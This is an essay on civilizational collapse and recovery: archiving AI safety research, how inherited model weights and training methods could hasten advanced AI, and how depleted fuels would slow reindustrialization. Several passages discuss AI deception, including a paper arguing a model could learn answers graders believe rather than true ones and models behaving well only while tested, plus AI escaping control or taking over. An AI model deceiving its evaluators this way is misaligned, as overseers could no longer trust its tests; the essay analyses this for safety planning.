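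This is the best argument for recovery because it does not depend on anyone preparing beforehand. Museums and universities already spend years deciphering damaged texts for much smaller rewards. But sponsors seeking profit would favour records of how to build AI, and they might not publish what they found. The same reader expected old records to lead people to invest in deep learning earlier. Safety research would benefit mainly if it were in the same archives, or if historians and governments looked for it.

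The prospects improve if the collapse comes after people have built an aligned superintelligence. Another reader thought survivors who tried hard to preserve its weights would very likely succeed. For the first couple of decades, they could run the system on existing hardware and ask it for advice. With its help, they could move the weights to longer-lasting storage and find the easiest way to keep a few chips working or make new ones.

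That plan needs electricity and undamaged data centres in the first years, which a nuclear war might not leave. It also needs survivors to know that the system they are preserving is aligned, and a collapse in 2026 would leave no system they could know this about.

### Could they rediscover it instead?

Survivors might not need the old alignment research if making AI capable also taught people how to align it. Peter Salib, a law professor who commented on MacAskill's draft, distinguished the chance of retaining alignment knowledge from the chance of rediscovering it. If alignment is easy and uses much the same techniques as building a capable system, any society that could build advanced AI could probably also align it. He thought that many current alignment techniques, especially those based on reinforcement learning, look closely related to capability techniques, but he noted that nobody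 knows whether the alignment techniques will work on superintelligence.

In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for some outputs and adjust its weights so that it produces more of them. To teach it mathematics, they reward correct solutions. To make it helpful and polite, they reward answers that people rate highly. Both kinds of training use nearly the same software and skills. Companies also have a commercial reason to make models helpful, because few customers would pay for one that ignored their instructions. A rebuilt AI industry would very probably rediscover this part of alignment on its own.

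Some recent accounts of alignment work suggest a broader overlap between AI capability and safety knowledge. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains that developers can guide a model with written principles only if it already has some grasp of ideas such as "helpful" and "harmless". A language model learns these ideas from the same text that teaches it everything else. The article also quotes Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, as saying that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as the models improve. Fewer people now expect developers to have to get alignment right on the first try, though Yudkowsky and others still fear that there will not be enough time for repeated attempts.

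*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think the overlap is incomplete. Two neural networks can perform equally well on their training data while computing their answers in essentially different ways, and may then behave differently in situations the training did not cover. Suppose one model has learned to give true answers and another to give answers that its graders will believe. Both get the same scores as long as the graders make no mistakes, and they give different answers only to questions where a false answer would fool the graders.

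The paper concludes that standard testing cannot provide adequate assurance for widely deployed, generally intelligent systems. It is a position paper that argues for a direction of research, and it does not show that any current model has this fault. But if its conclusion is right, a company could build a model that passes every commercial test and still not know how to tell which kind of model it has. Learning to tell takes separate research into how training data shapes a network's internal structure, and a company can make money for years without doing that research.

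A rebuilt society would therefore probably rediscover how to make AI systems behave well in ordinary use, but it might not rediscover how to check that they would still behave well when the stakes were highest. How serious this would be depends on how hard alignment is. If developers only need to train away faults they can easily see, they would rediscover the methods almost automatically. The old research on finding faults would be very valuable to survivors if the dangerous ones are hidden.

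Inherited capability could also weaken Leike's argument when applied to a rerun. Developers in the first run have released many models, each modestly better than the last, and have learned from each one's failures. Engineers working from old textbooks would have no commercial reason to repeat all those steps. They might go from their first large computers to highly capable models in a few jumps, with fewer minor failures to learn from. Survivors who inherited less might rediscover safety methods more reliably, because they would have to develop AI gradually.

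### Archives, backup kits and havens

The most detailed plan for preserving safety knowledge is a forum post, *Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe*, which appeared by June 2022. Its pseudonymous author wanted to start with a dataset of all alignment research, which EleutherAI, a group of open-source AI researchers, was then assembling. It could be stored on anything from CDs, which might last 50 years, to printed paper, which could last 500 or more and needs no equipment to read. Volunteers around the world would get small grants to store "alignment backup kits" in secure places. A basic kit would hold only research from before the collapse, while an advanced one would let survivors add their own work.

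The author also proposed havens where alignment researchers could keep working after a catastrophe. Organizers would buy the sites in advance, stock them with food, and choose places where farming or fishing could produce a surplus, so that some residents could spend much of their time on research. They would list which researchers to bring first, and the researchers would move in at moments of extreme danger, before a catastrophe struck. The community would need firm rules about who could join, since too many refugees could make it collapse.

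The post does not mention any kits being sent out or havens being bought. Its author offered some initial funding and looked for other people to run the projects. The author also said there would probably be no public updates about the havens even if they were going well, so the lack of news does not prove that nobody built one. One person who replied had printed several copies of *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* in the hope that some would survive. The book is a collection of Yudkowsky's essays, which are mostly about clear thinking and contain little that would help an engineer align a model.

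A more developed effort is the EA Archive, which Aaron Bergman announced in July 2023. It preserves material on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do good, so AI safety is not its main purpose. *About the EA Archive* describes a core folder of 2 gigabytes and a full collection of up to 51 gigabytes. The project relies on people downloading copies onto their own computers or flash drives, especially in places such as New Zealand, Iceland and Argentina. Bergman offered to buy flash drives for people in priority regions. He had also set up a website but abandoned it because it was more trouble than it was worth.

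Bergman was not sure that the archive was necessary, but he thought there was about a 70% chance that he would have done at least as much if he had researched the matter more thoroughly. The best argument for projects like his is that the material is specialized. If only New Zealand survived a war intact, its libraries and laptops would preserve an enormous amount of general science without any special effort. Papers that only a few thousand people had ever read would be much more likely to disappear. Alignment research fits that description better than machine learning does, so an extra copy of it should be worth more.

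Text is also cheap to store. According to the page, the plain text of every post on the Effective Altruism Forum is about 100 megabytes, which would fill about 110 printed books. Archival film costs roughly $30 per gigabyte, so a copy of the EA Archive's core folder would cost about $60, compared with about $30,000 for a terabyte of model weights.

MacAskill supports printing and archiving safety research, and thinks it could be worth a great deal for very little money. One person replying to him suggested a yearly record of the most important safety papers. Another, who had built a related archive but not updated it for a couple of years, said it would be easy to add a good collection of safety papers if one existed. The obstacle seems to be that nobody has taken responsibility for choosing the papers and keeping the collection current.

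Choosing carefully which AI safety research to preserve would matter more than collecting everything. Survivors faced with thousands of undated preprints would not know where to begin or which results had held up. From a short printed guide, they could learn what developers had tried, what went wrong, and how the problem got past testing. Reports of failures may also stay useful longer than instructions. Developers might build superintelligence with methods very different from today's, which could make a recipe for today's models useless. A record of a model behaving well only while its developers were testing it would still be a useful warning.

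The case for havens is weaker. Their main benefit would be preserving experienced researchers' intuitions, which newcomers may not be able to learn from papers. A commenter on the post also argued that developing AI takes much more capital than alignment work does, so a poorer world would slow AI development more than alignment. But if alignment research needs powerful models, as Anthropic argues, researchers on a self-sufficient farm could do only theoretical work. In a long collapse, their skills would also have to pass through several generations of people who had never seen a large model.

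Another reply warned that a plan to save a chosen list of researchers could turn public opinion against the field, even if no catastrophe came. In films, privileged people who escape to an ark while everyone else dies are usually the villains. The author hoped that people would see a difference between saving researchers so they could continue their work and rich people saving themselves. A printed archive avoids this problem because nobody has to be left out of it.

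### Should a safety archive leave out AI methods?

A safety archive could make matters worse if it also included instructions for building powerful AI. Safety knowledge would be hard to separate from capability knowledge. A paper on training models from human ratings is safety research, but it also describes how to make a better chatbot. A paper on a model's hidden reasoning may have to explain how that model works. Salib's argument implies that the more alignment and capability techniques overlap, the more capability knowledge a safety archive would contain, and the more safety knowledge a capability archive would contain.

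In most collapses this would do little harm, because many libraries would still have machine-learning textbooks describing the same methods. The archive would mainly add the safety papers, which few other places would hold. The danger is greatest after a collapse so severe that the archive is one of the few technical records left. It could then give people decades of AI progress that they would otherwise have had to make themselves. They would still have to rebuild the chip industry before they could use it, and they would receive the warnings together with the methods.

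Archivists could reduce the danger by leaving out model weights and training code. Weights take up the most space, training code does the most to speed up development, and readers can understand most safety findings without either. Archivists could also print the warnings, test results and failure reports in plain language, and put the more technical papers on film that only a society with computers could decode. Survivors would then learn about the danger long before they could learn the techniques. Withholding much more would be a mistake if Cotton-Barratt's counter-suggestion is right, because later safety researchers would need to know enough about the old models to build some of their own to study.

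## Would inherited models and methods bring dangerous AI sooner?

In this section, "sooner" means in fewer years after a society regains computers. A society that had to rebuild its chip industry might reach dangerous AI a century later than we would, but still take fewer years to get there once it had computers again. The first time, about 80 years passed between the first electronic computers and the models of 2026. Rebuilders might need much less time if they could run old models, train new ones with old methods, and raise money from people who already knew that AI works.

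### Running an old model instead of training a new one

Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training a language model takes about six operations per active weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Running the finished model takes about two per active weight for each token it reads or writes. Training therefore takes only about three times as much compute per token, but it takes far more in total because it uses trillions of tokens, while answering a question may use a few thousand.

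DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, its initial training used 33 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, so this stage took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations (6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion). A machine doing 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of one high-end AI chip from 2022, would need about 307 years to do that many. The true time would be longer, because this estimate leaves out failed experiments and the later stages of training, and real training runs fall well short of peak speed.

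The same machine could run the finished model straight away if it had enough memory. Each token takes about 10^11 operations, so in theory the machine could produce 10,000 tokens a second. Memory is the harder requirement, because any of the 1.6 trillion weights may be needed for the next token. DeepSeek stores most of them in half a byte each, so they take about 0.8 terabytes, roughly ten times the memory of a typical chip of that speed. The model could also run from slower storage, but it would produce tokens more slowly.

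Suppose one copy of the model writes 100 tokens a second. The chips needed to repeat its initial training in a year could instead run about 31,000 copies at once. Rebuilders who inherited the weights could therefore run one copy with about 1/31,000 of that computing capacity. If their capacity doubled every two years, they could run the model about 30 years before they could have trained it.

The head start would be shorter if computing capacity grew faster. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used for notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year. If capacity grew at that rate, the head start would be about 7 years.

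Smaller models need even less. DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion weights per token, and DeepSeek reports that with long reasoning it performs about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on reasoning tests. ASCI Red, an American supercomputer of the late 1990s, was the first to pass a trillion operations a second and had several hundred gigabytes of memory. It could have held Flash's weights and, at a tenth of its peak speed, produced about four tokens a second, or a 10,000-token answer in about 45 minutes. A society with the computers of 1997 could therefore have run, slowly, a model that our civilization did not train until 2026.

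Survivors would also inherit years of work on making models cheap to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributed about 3-fold a year to better algorithms. But the techniques that make models cheaper to run often make them more complicated. DeepSeek-V4 combines two ways of compressing earlier text, and a routing system chooses which weights to use for each token. Someone who found the weights without the code would have to reconstruct these mechanisms from the technical report, if they had it.

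### How much compute would old methods save?

Better methods also lower the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. *Compute-intensive models*, a public table of large AI systems, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Three years later, the initial training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro took less than half as much. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro does better on standard reasoning tests than GPT-5.2, a much later model than GPT-4.

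Estimates of the general rate of progress vary widely. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 200 model evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with two similar figures: a guess of about 4-fold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the 3-fold a year from *The Price of Progress*. The last figure is about the cost of running models rather than training them, so the agreement is weaker than it looks.

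More recent estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of ability and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level falls about 6-fold a year, with a range from no fall to 50-fold. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by the research organization Epoch AI, gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

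MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure. It forecasts about 20-fold catch-up progress over the coming year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to match an earlier model's abilities falls, and it is the kind of progress that matters most to rebuilders.

The table applies each central rate to GPT-4 for the three and a half years from its release to October 2026.

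| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | FLOP needed to match GPT-4 | Time at 10^15 FLOP a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No progress | none | 2.1 × 10^25 | 665 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.8-fold | 5.5 × 10^23 | 17 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6-fold | 4.0 × 10^22 | 15 months |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 6.6 × 10^21 | 11 weeks |
| MIRI | 20-fold | 5.9 × 10^20 | 1 week |

The uncertainty within each estimate is as large as the differences between them. Two of the ranges extend up to 50-fold a year, and at that rate the machine would match GPT-4 in under seven hours, which is not believable. A rate that might hold for one year cannot safely be compounded over several. Still, even the lowest central estimate implies that rebuilders with today's methods could match GPT-4 with about a fortieth of the compute OpenAI used.

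They might not get the whole saving from textbooks, though, because much of it may come from better data. Epoch AI points out that DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient, but the two designs don't differ enough to explain that. Companies have also put enormous effort into filtering their training text and using AI to write more of it. Textbooks on neural networks could not supply 33 trillion tokens of training text, the equivalent of 330 million books of 100,000 tokens each, and few survivors would have kept such a collection.

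Rebuilders could partly replace the lost data by having an inherited model write new training text. They could also train a smaller model to imitate the inherited one, a method called distillation. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, the small model DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the original, BERT, and took only 3% as much compute to train. Old weights and old methods are therefore more useful together than separately.

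### Savings that grow with compute

The saving also seems to depend on how much compute people have. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Most of these improvements saved about the same proportion of compute at every model size, and together they reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10.

Two other improvements saved more compute as models grew. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced networks that read text one token at a time. The other was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. Extrapolating from their experiments, the researchers estimated that all the improvements together reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 20 at 10^16 FLOP and 3,360 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

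Epoch AI is cautious about this result because the experiments stop at around 10^18 FLOP, so applying it to large models requires a very long extrapolation. If the pattern holds, inherited methods would make little difference to a society with its first computers. The Cray-1, a leading supercomputer of 1976, would have needed about two years to do 10^16 operations. Cutting the computation 20-fold would reduce that to about five weeks, but the model would still be tiny and harmless.

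Inherited methods would help a rebuilt society most once it had plenty of compute. They would therefore speed up AI progress most in the last years before dangerous AI, when people would have the least time to react.

Gundlach and colleagues also note that improvements of this kind can look unimpressive in small experiments, so researchers with little compute may overlook them. In our own history, researchers published the transformer in 2017 and the better rule for dividing compute in 2022. Rebuilders could read about both in a few pages of a textbook and plan for them decades before they could have discovered them by experiment.

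### Knowing that AI works

For most of the history of neural networks, the people who funded them had no idea whether the technology would ever be very useful. One reader of MacAskill's draft expected rebuilders to search old records for profitable ideas. The reader thought that, with those records as a guide, the whole economy might grow faster than ours did and money might go into deep learning earlier.

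Companies catch up quickly once someone else has shown that a method works. Epoch AI notes that within months, and with less training compute, DeepSeek seemed to match OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. *DeepSeek-V4* puts the company's newest model about 3 to 6 months behind the best closed ones. But DeepSeek had chips, experienced engineers and rival models to study. Rebuilders would start with none of these, so their delays would be much longer.

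Even an investor certain of success could not have built modern AI in the 1970s, because they could not have bought enough compute. Confidence would have helped more later, when companies could have built much larger models but were not sure that doing so was worth the money. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a thousandfold increase takes about five years. A company that already knew the result could make that increase in one step if the chips existed.

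Knowing about AI could also bring chips back sooner, because the prospect of AI could give a rebuilt civilization a reason to start building chip factories.

Private investors would probably still wait until the reward was fairly close. At an interest rate of 5%, a dollar expected in 50 years is worth about 9 cents today, and a dollar expected in 10 years is worth about 61 cents. A government that wanted AI for military reasons might start much earlier.

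The reader who made the argument was unsure whether earlier investment would be good or bad. Faster growth could leave people with more to share and less reason to fight over it. But AI progress already seems alarmingly fast, and it could be even faster if everyone knew from the start how valuable the result would be. The effect on AI progress seems more important for safety. A richer society could afford more safety research, but rivals who were all certain of AI's value would each have a strong reason not to wait for that research.

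### On surviving hardware, and on new chips

Model weights would matter most in two separate periods. The first would be the decades after the collapse, while some old hardware still worked. Survivors could use AI without a data centre. In 2025, Epoch AI found that one top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The true gap may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. A town with a gaming computer and some solar panels could still have a useful AI adviser for years.

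The main danger in this period would be misuse, for example by an armed group that wanted help with weapons or propaganda. Making AI more capable would be much harder. A thousand AI chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second, could in theory repeat DeepSeek-V4-Pro's initial training in about four months, but survivors would also need about a megawatt of steady power, spare parts, specialists and an enormous amount of text. A country that had escaped most of the destruction might manage this. Elsewhere, AI would be no more capable than the best surviving model, and the number of machines able to run it would fall every year.

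The second period would begin when people could make powerful chips again. The old weights would matter then only if someone had kept copying them, which is far from certain. Because computing capacity would be growing, people who began by running an old model could go on to train a better one, so the second period carries more of the existential risk, even if the first causes more immediate harm.

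The gap between the two periods could be short or very long. If a few chip factories survived, new chips might arrive before the old ones failed, and people could use AI throughout. After a setback of a century, several generations might have to look after files that no machine could run.

### How dangerous are today's open models?

Survivors of a collapse in late 2026 would inherit open models not far behind the best closed ones. In DeepSeek's tests of long tasks that use software tools, its open model V4-Pro did slightly worse than the leading closed models. In the company's internal tests, it beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and approached Claude Opus 4.5. The French company Mistral (2026) also offers an open-weight model of similar design, Mistral Large 4, with 52 billion active weights out of 1.05 trillion.

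Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models*, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide, because developers cannot tune their models to questions they have not seen. By either measure, open models alone would give survivors roughly what the leading companies had less than a year before the collapse.

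Most of these benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning and programming, so they provide little evidence about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or could itself escape its users' control. Experience provides somewhat more, because many people have been running models of about this ability and civilization has survived. This suggests that simply running one is unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. It is weaker evidence about the effects of misuse after a collapse, when there might be no working hospitals, police or computer-security teams to limit the damage.

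The greater danger is that people could use old models to build better ones. Chips that could train one V4-Pro in a year could instead run 31,000 copies of it, and some of those copies could work on AI research. If better AI then did better research, progress might accelerate without any new chips.

Whether AI progress would accelerate depends on the returns to AI software research, which are roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If that number is above one, each round of improvement makes the next one faster, but if it is below one, the process gradually runs out. The estimates Epoch AI reviews range from below one to above it.

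The process may also need more compute as it goes on, if the most important improvements work only in large models. That would hold back a rebuilt society with few chips more than it would hold back today's companies.

Rebuilders with old weights would therefore have 2026-level AI again much sooner than anything more capable. Distillation usually produces a model about as good as the original, or slightly worse. Rebuilders would need more compute than DeepSeek had, or better methods than they inherited, to go well beyond the original. They might use old models for years or decades before they could build better ones.

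If the collapse came after companies had built AI capable of taking over, there would be no such pause. If that AI's weights survived, the danger could return as soon as people had a computer able to run them. Inheriting an open model from 2026 is much less worrying than inheriting a dangerous one from, say, 2035.

### Could old models help?

A long pause at the 2026 level of AI capability could be very useful for safety, especially if Anthropic is right that safety research needs capable models. Rebuilders with old model weights could test for deception and practise supervising AI perhaps 7 to 30 years before anyone could train a comparable system. Pre-collapse researchers often had only months with each model before a stronger one replaced it.

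The models could also help survivors preserve knowledge. While the old hardware still worked, people could ask a model to explain difficult safety papers, suggest exercises for students and draft a plain textbook to print. They could also ask about farming, medicine or chip-making. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training text would fill about 130 terabytes at four bytes a token, while its weights take up less than one terabyte. The weights cannot reproduce most of that text accurately, but they hold far more practical information than survivors could carry on paper.

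Mistakes in the inherited models' answers would be a serious problem. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Pro still trails Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in tests of knowledge, and every current model sometimes gives false answers that sound certain. A farmer would find out about bad advice at the next harvest, but a safety researcher given a faulty test for deception might never learn that it was faulty. Asking several companies' models would catch some mistakes, but the models learned from much of the same text and could make the same ones.

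Survivors would also need a reason to trust the model. In 2026, a developer can say that a model behaves well in the situations its staff have tested. Decades later, the people using a copy might not know who made it, what those tests covered or whether someone had altered it since. They could safely use it to explain a paper that they could then check for themselves, but letting it design the safeguards for its successor would be much riskier.

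The same models would also write software and design chips for AI developers. As with inherited methods, they would probably help safety research more than AI development while chips were scarce, and development more once chips were plentiful. Old models would therefore be most valuable to a society that began using them for serious safety research before it had enough compute to build better ones.

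## Would used-up fuels and ores slow the return to advanced computing?

A society that has lost its chip factories would need iron, cement, glass, engines and electricity before it could rebuild them, and making these takes a great deal of energy. The first industrial societies got that energy from coal near the surface and later from oil in shallow wells, and people have since burned much of what was easiest to reach. If this slowed the return of industry, advanced AI would also come later.

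### What people burned and what they only moved

Most of the metal people use can be recovered and used again, unlike the fuel they burn. Lewis Dartnell, a scientist who wrote *The Knowledge*, a book on rebuilding civilization from scratch, made this point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity. He said that even a thousand years after a collapse, the corroded frame of a skyscraper would be as good as a rich ore. People could smelt and forge it with the methods of the 1600s and 1700s.

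Survivors would have plenty of scrap metal. The world makes more than 1.5 billion tonnes of steel a year, so a decade's output is at least 15 billion tonnes, or about 19 tonnes for each of 800 million survivors. Britain made a little over 2 million tonnes of iron in 1850, roughly a tenth of a tonne per person. Survivors could lose 90% of that decade's steel under rubble and still have almost 2 tonnes each. Scrap also saves fuel, because a blacksmith can reshape sound steel without smelting ore. Remelting aluminium takes about a twentieth of the energy needed to make it from ore.

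Dartnell expects that people starting again would struggle to find much oil, because we have become very good at extracting it. Refineries and storage tanks would hold large stocks at first, but these might leak away or burn before anyone could use them.

Coal is less depleted than oil. Proved reserves come to roughly a trillion tonnes, enough for more than a century of mining at present rates. Reserves include only coal that companies can mine profitably with modern equipment, so the total doesn't show how much people could reach with hand tools. But Britain mined only about 50 million tonnes in 1850, so 1% of the reserves would supply an industry of that size for 200 years.

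Large deposits of this coal remain near the surface, where they are easy to reach. Rodriguez points out that a single surface mine in the United States, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain in 1850. A forum post, *Should we buy coal mines?*, gives 66 million tons for the same mine, which is still more than Britain's total. But survivors could not dig coal nearly as fast without giant shovels and railways.

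The location of the remaining coal may matter more than the total amount. The North Antelope Rochelle mine is in Wyoming, far from any port, and Dartnell names China and Russia as places with a lot of coal near the surface. Britain industrialized with coal near its towns, rivers and coasts. Survivors who lived more than a few days' walk from a shallow seam might have to manage without coal until somebody built a railway or canal.

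A few other materials would be harder to replace than iron. Rodriguez notes that people have already taken most of the sulfur from easily reached volcanic deposits. Sulfur is the main ingredient of sulfuric acid, which is needed to make fertilizer, batteries and many industrial chemicals. Survivors could get sulfur from pyrite, a common mineral, but only with more advanced chemistry. Phosphorus, another fertilizer ingredient, washes off fields into lakes and oceans. Rodriguez thinks enough remains in the ground for several centuries of farming.

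### Heat for iron and cement

Depletion would probably do the most damage early on, when people need very high temperatures but have little electricity. In an essay excerpted in the blog post *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015), Dartnell explains that electric motors could replace steam engines for moving things, but making iron, steel, brick, mortar, cement and glass takes intense heat. Mirrors can concentrate sunlight enough to raise steam and drive some chemical processes, but they have difficulty reaching blast-furnace temperatures and work poorly in cloudy climates. He concludes that there are few good options except burning something.

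The main substitute is charcoal, made by heating wood with little air. It burns hotter than coal and contains fewer impurities, and ironmakers relied on it before they learned to use coal. *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?* (Lall, 2015), a summary of the same essay, presents Brazil as the answer to the fuel problem because companies there still make iron with charcoal on an industrial scale. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that he thought a large fraction of Brazil's steel came from charcoal furnaces fed by sustainably managed forests, though he gave no figure.

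Brazil shows that modern industry can make iron with charcoal, but it is weaker evidence that a poor society could industrialize that way. Eucalyptus grows unusually fast in Brazil's climate, and the companies that burn it can use chainsaws, lorries and roads produced by an economy that runs on coal and oil. Charcoal also crumbles under heavy loads, which limits the size of furnaces.

Land would also limit how much iron could be made with charcoal. In round numbers, if a hectare of plantation yields 10 tonnes of dry wood a year, 4 tonnes of wood make 1 tonne of charcoal, and a furnace burns 1 tonne of charcoal per tonne of iron, then each hectare supports 2.5 tonnes of iron a year. At that rate, Britain's iron output in 1850 would have needed about 8,000 square kilometres of plantation, less than 4% of the island. The world's present steel output would need about 6 million square kilometres,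 or 70% of the area of Brazil.

But a society needs fuel for more than iron. A tonne of coal gives about as much heat as 1.5 tonnes of dry wood, so replacing all the coal Britain mined in 1850 would have taken about 75 million tonnes of wood a year. Woodland yielding 10 tonnes a hectare each year would have to cover a third of the island to supply that much. At 3 tonnes a hectare, which is closer to the yield of slow-growing natural woodland, it would need more land than the whole island has. A society could therefore make a useful amount of iron with charcoal, but it could not heat homes, fire bricks and run factories with wood on the scale that Victorian Britain did with coal.

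A much smaller population would have more forest per person. Dartnell expects trees to grow back over abandoned farms within a decade or two, so survivors might have plenty of wood without planting any. But a collapse that killed 90% of people would still leave about as many as lived in the mid-eighteenth century. Britain had long since turned to coal by then, because by Elizabethan times people had cut down the forests near towns and wood prices had begun to rise. Wood is bulky, so a town without cheap transport could get little from a forest hundreds of kilometres away.

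Dartnell may also be too pessimistic about electric heat. Electric arc furnaces already make most American steel, largely from scrap, which survivors would have. A region with rivers suited to hydropower and a ruined city nearby for scrap could in principle melt steel without coal or charcoal. It would first need generators, heavy cables and a large, steady power supply, so scarce fuel would still slow recovery for the first few generations but matter less afterwards.

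### Engines and electricity

Early steam engines were so inefficient that they made sense mainly where coal was almost free, such as at a coal mine. Dartnell, in an essay excerpted in *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016), doubts that people without readily mined coal would ever get the chance to test such wasteful prototypes. They might also struggle to build an internal combustion engine without first learning from simpler steam engines.

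This is a serious obstacle for a society that has to invent everything again, but a much smaller one if it has inherited designs. Survivors with an engineering textbook could skip the worst engines and build a fairly efficient one first. Old machines would help too. Rodriguez notes that the first precise metal screw threads took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement, and that survivors who salvaged one long precision screw could use it to cut many more. In the 1980s a machinist built an entire metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal, and others have since done the same.

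Those advantages depend on knowledge surviving. *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*, an article from Long Now, a foundation that promotes long-term thinking, quotes Dartnell's verdict on industrializing without fossil fuels: "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult." His best hope is a fairly small population that burns wood for heat and gets its electricity from renewable sources. Even this assumes that people still know how to build efficient turbines and engines, which they might have forgotten.

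Electricity may be easier. People used wind and water to grind flour and saw timber long before they had coal, and a waterwheel that turns a millstone can also turn a generator. During the Bosnian War, civilians made floating generators out of car alternators and other salvaged parts. Rodriguez also cites a test in which a traditional windmill fitted with a generator produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours in a year. That is more than the 40,000 kilowatt-hours of energy, in all forms, that supports an average European for a year.

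Survivors could keep using old solar panels. A panel loses roughly 1% of its output each year, so an undamaged one would still give more than three-quarters of its original power after 25 years. Making new panels would be much harder. Dartnell explains that solar cells need silicon almost as pure as that in computer chips, and a society able to purify it must already have a good energy supply. Survivors who relied on firewood would have to build dams and windmills first, and countries with few rivers or little wind would fall behind.

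### Chips and data centres

By the time people could make chips, fuel would no longer be the main difficulty. Repeating DeepSeek-V4-Pro's initial training on a thousand high-end chips, for example, would in theory take roughly 2.7 million kilowatt-hours, which about 54 of the converted windmills could generate in a year. A real run would need several times more electricity, but a single modest dam could supply it.

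Making chips is far harder than powering them. The designer Thomas Thwaites tried to build a toaster from raw materials, smelting the ore and making the plastic himself, and Long Now reports that it worked for thirty seconds. A modern chip factory depends on thousands of suppliers of extremely pure chemicals, lenses, pumps and measuring instruments, who each depend on other suppliers. Even with unlimited coal, a society would need a large, educated population and a lot of trade to support so many specialists.

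Depletion matters mainly because it could keep society too small or too poor to support chipmaking. Supplying 800 million people with as much energy as present-day Europeans use would take about 640 million of those windmills. If expensive energy kept most people in farming and forestry, few would be left to design lenses or purify silicon. A rich region with excellent hydropower might still build chips much earlier than the rest of the world, and an AI developer needs only one working chip industry.

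Chip makers also use some materials that would be hard to get from scrap. Silicon is abundant in sand, but helium, which they use for cooling, comes mostly from natural gas fields and escapes into the atmosphere after use. Rarer metals are scattered in small amounts through billions of old devices and would be harder to recover than steel beams. Engineers might find substitutes, but each one could require redesigning a process they had hoped to copy from a book.

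### A barrier or a delay?

People who worry about irrecoverable collapse describe accessible fossil fuel as a one-time endowment. Once it is used up, a later civilization cannot follow the same route to industry, and nobody has shown that another route would get there. Beckstead warned in the GiveWell post that if scientific progress stalled for a long time after a catastrophe, people might burn almost all the remaining fossil fuels without finding replacements. Retracing our technological history would then be much harder. He still thought recovery significantly more likely than not.

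In Beckstead's version, however, most of the depletion happens after the catastrophe. A population that could still run oil wells and coal mines but not improve its technology would use up the remaining fuel slowly, perhaps over centuries. A sudden collapse that stopped the mines would leave that fuel in the ground.

The economist Robin Hanson thought depletion would probably matter little, because past growth rates do not seem to depend much on natural resources (quoted in Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk). He expected survivors to regain our population and productivity within 20,000 years once they could share innovations and grow as fast as earlier farming societies had. Shulman reviewed reasons why rebuilding would be easier or harder the second time, and guessed that the risk of never recovering from a nuclear war that killed the overwhelming majority of people was "on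 the lower end".

Tomasik leaned towards their view but saw a gap in Hanson's argument. Growth would be impossible with no resources at all, so it might depend on them completely below some minimum, even if it depends little on them above that level. Past growth rates cannot show where that minimum lies, because no society has had to industrialize with its best fuels already gone.

The disagreement arises partly from asking different questions. Hanson was asking whether civilization would recover at all, and on his timescale a delay of several centuries is minor. But a delay that long matters for how a rebuilt civilization would develop, because it is enough time for languages, governments and most memories of the old world to change. Depletion could therefore pose little threat to eventual recovery and still greatly affect who develops advanced AI, and when.

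How much depleted resources would slow recovery depends partly on what caused the first Industrial Revolution, and historians disagree about that. Joel Mokyr, one of the scholars Beckstead consulted, attributed it to an unusual scientific culture that valued experiment and wanted to turn discoveries into useful machines. If he is right, survivors who kept that culture would already have the rarest requirement for industrializing again. Other historians think abundant resources were essential. If they are right, a society with excellent books but no cheap fuel could remain preindustrial for a long time.

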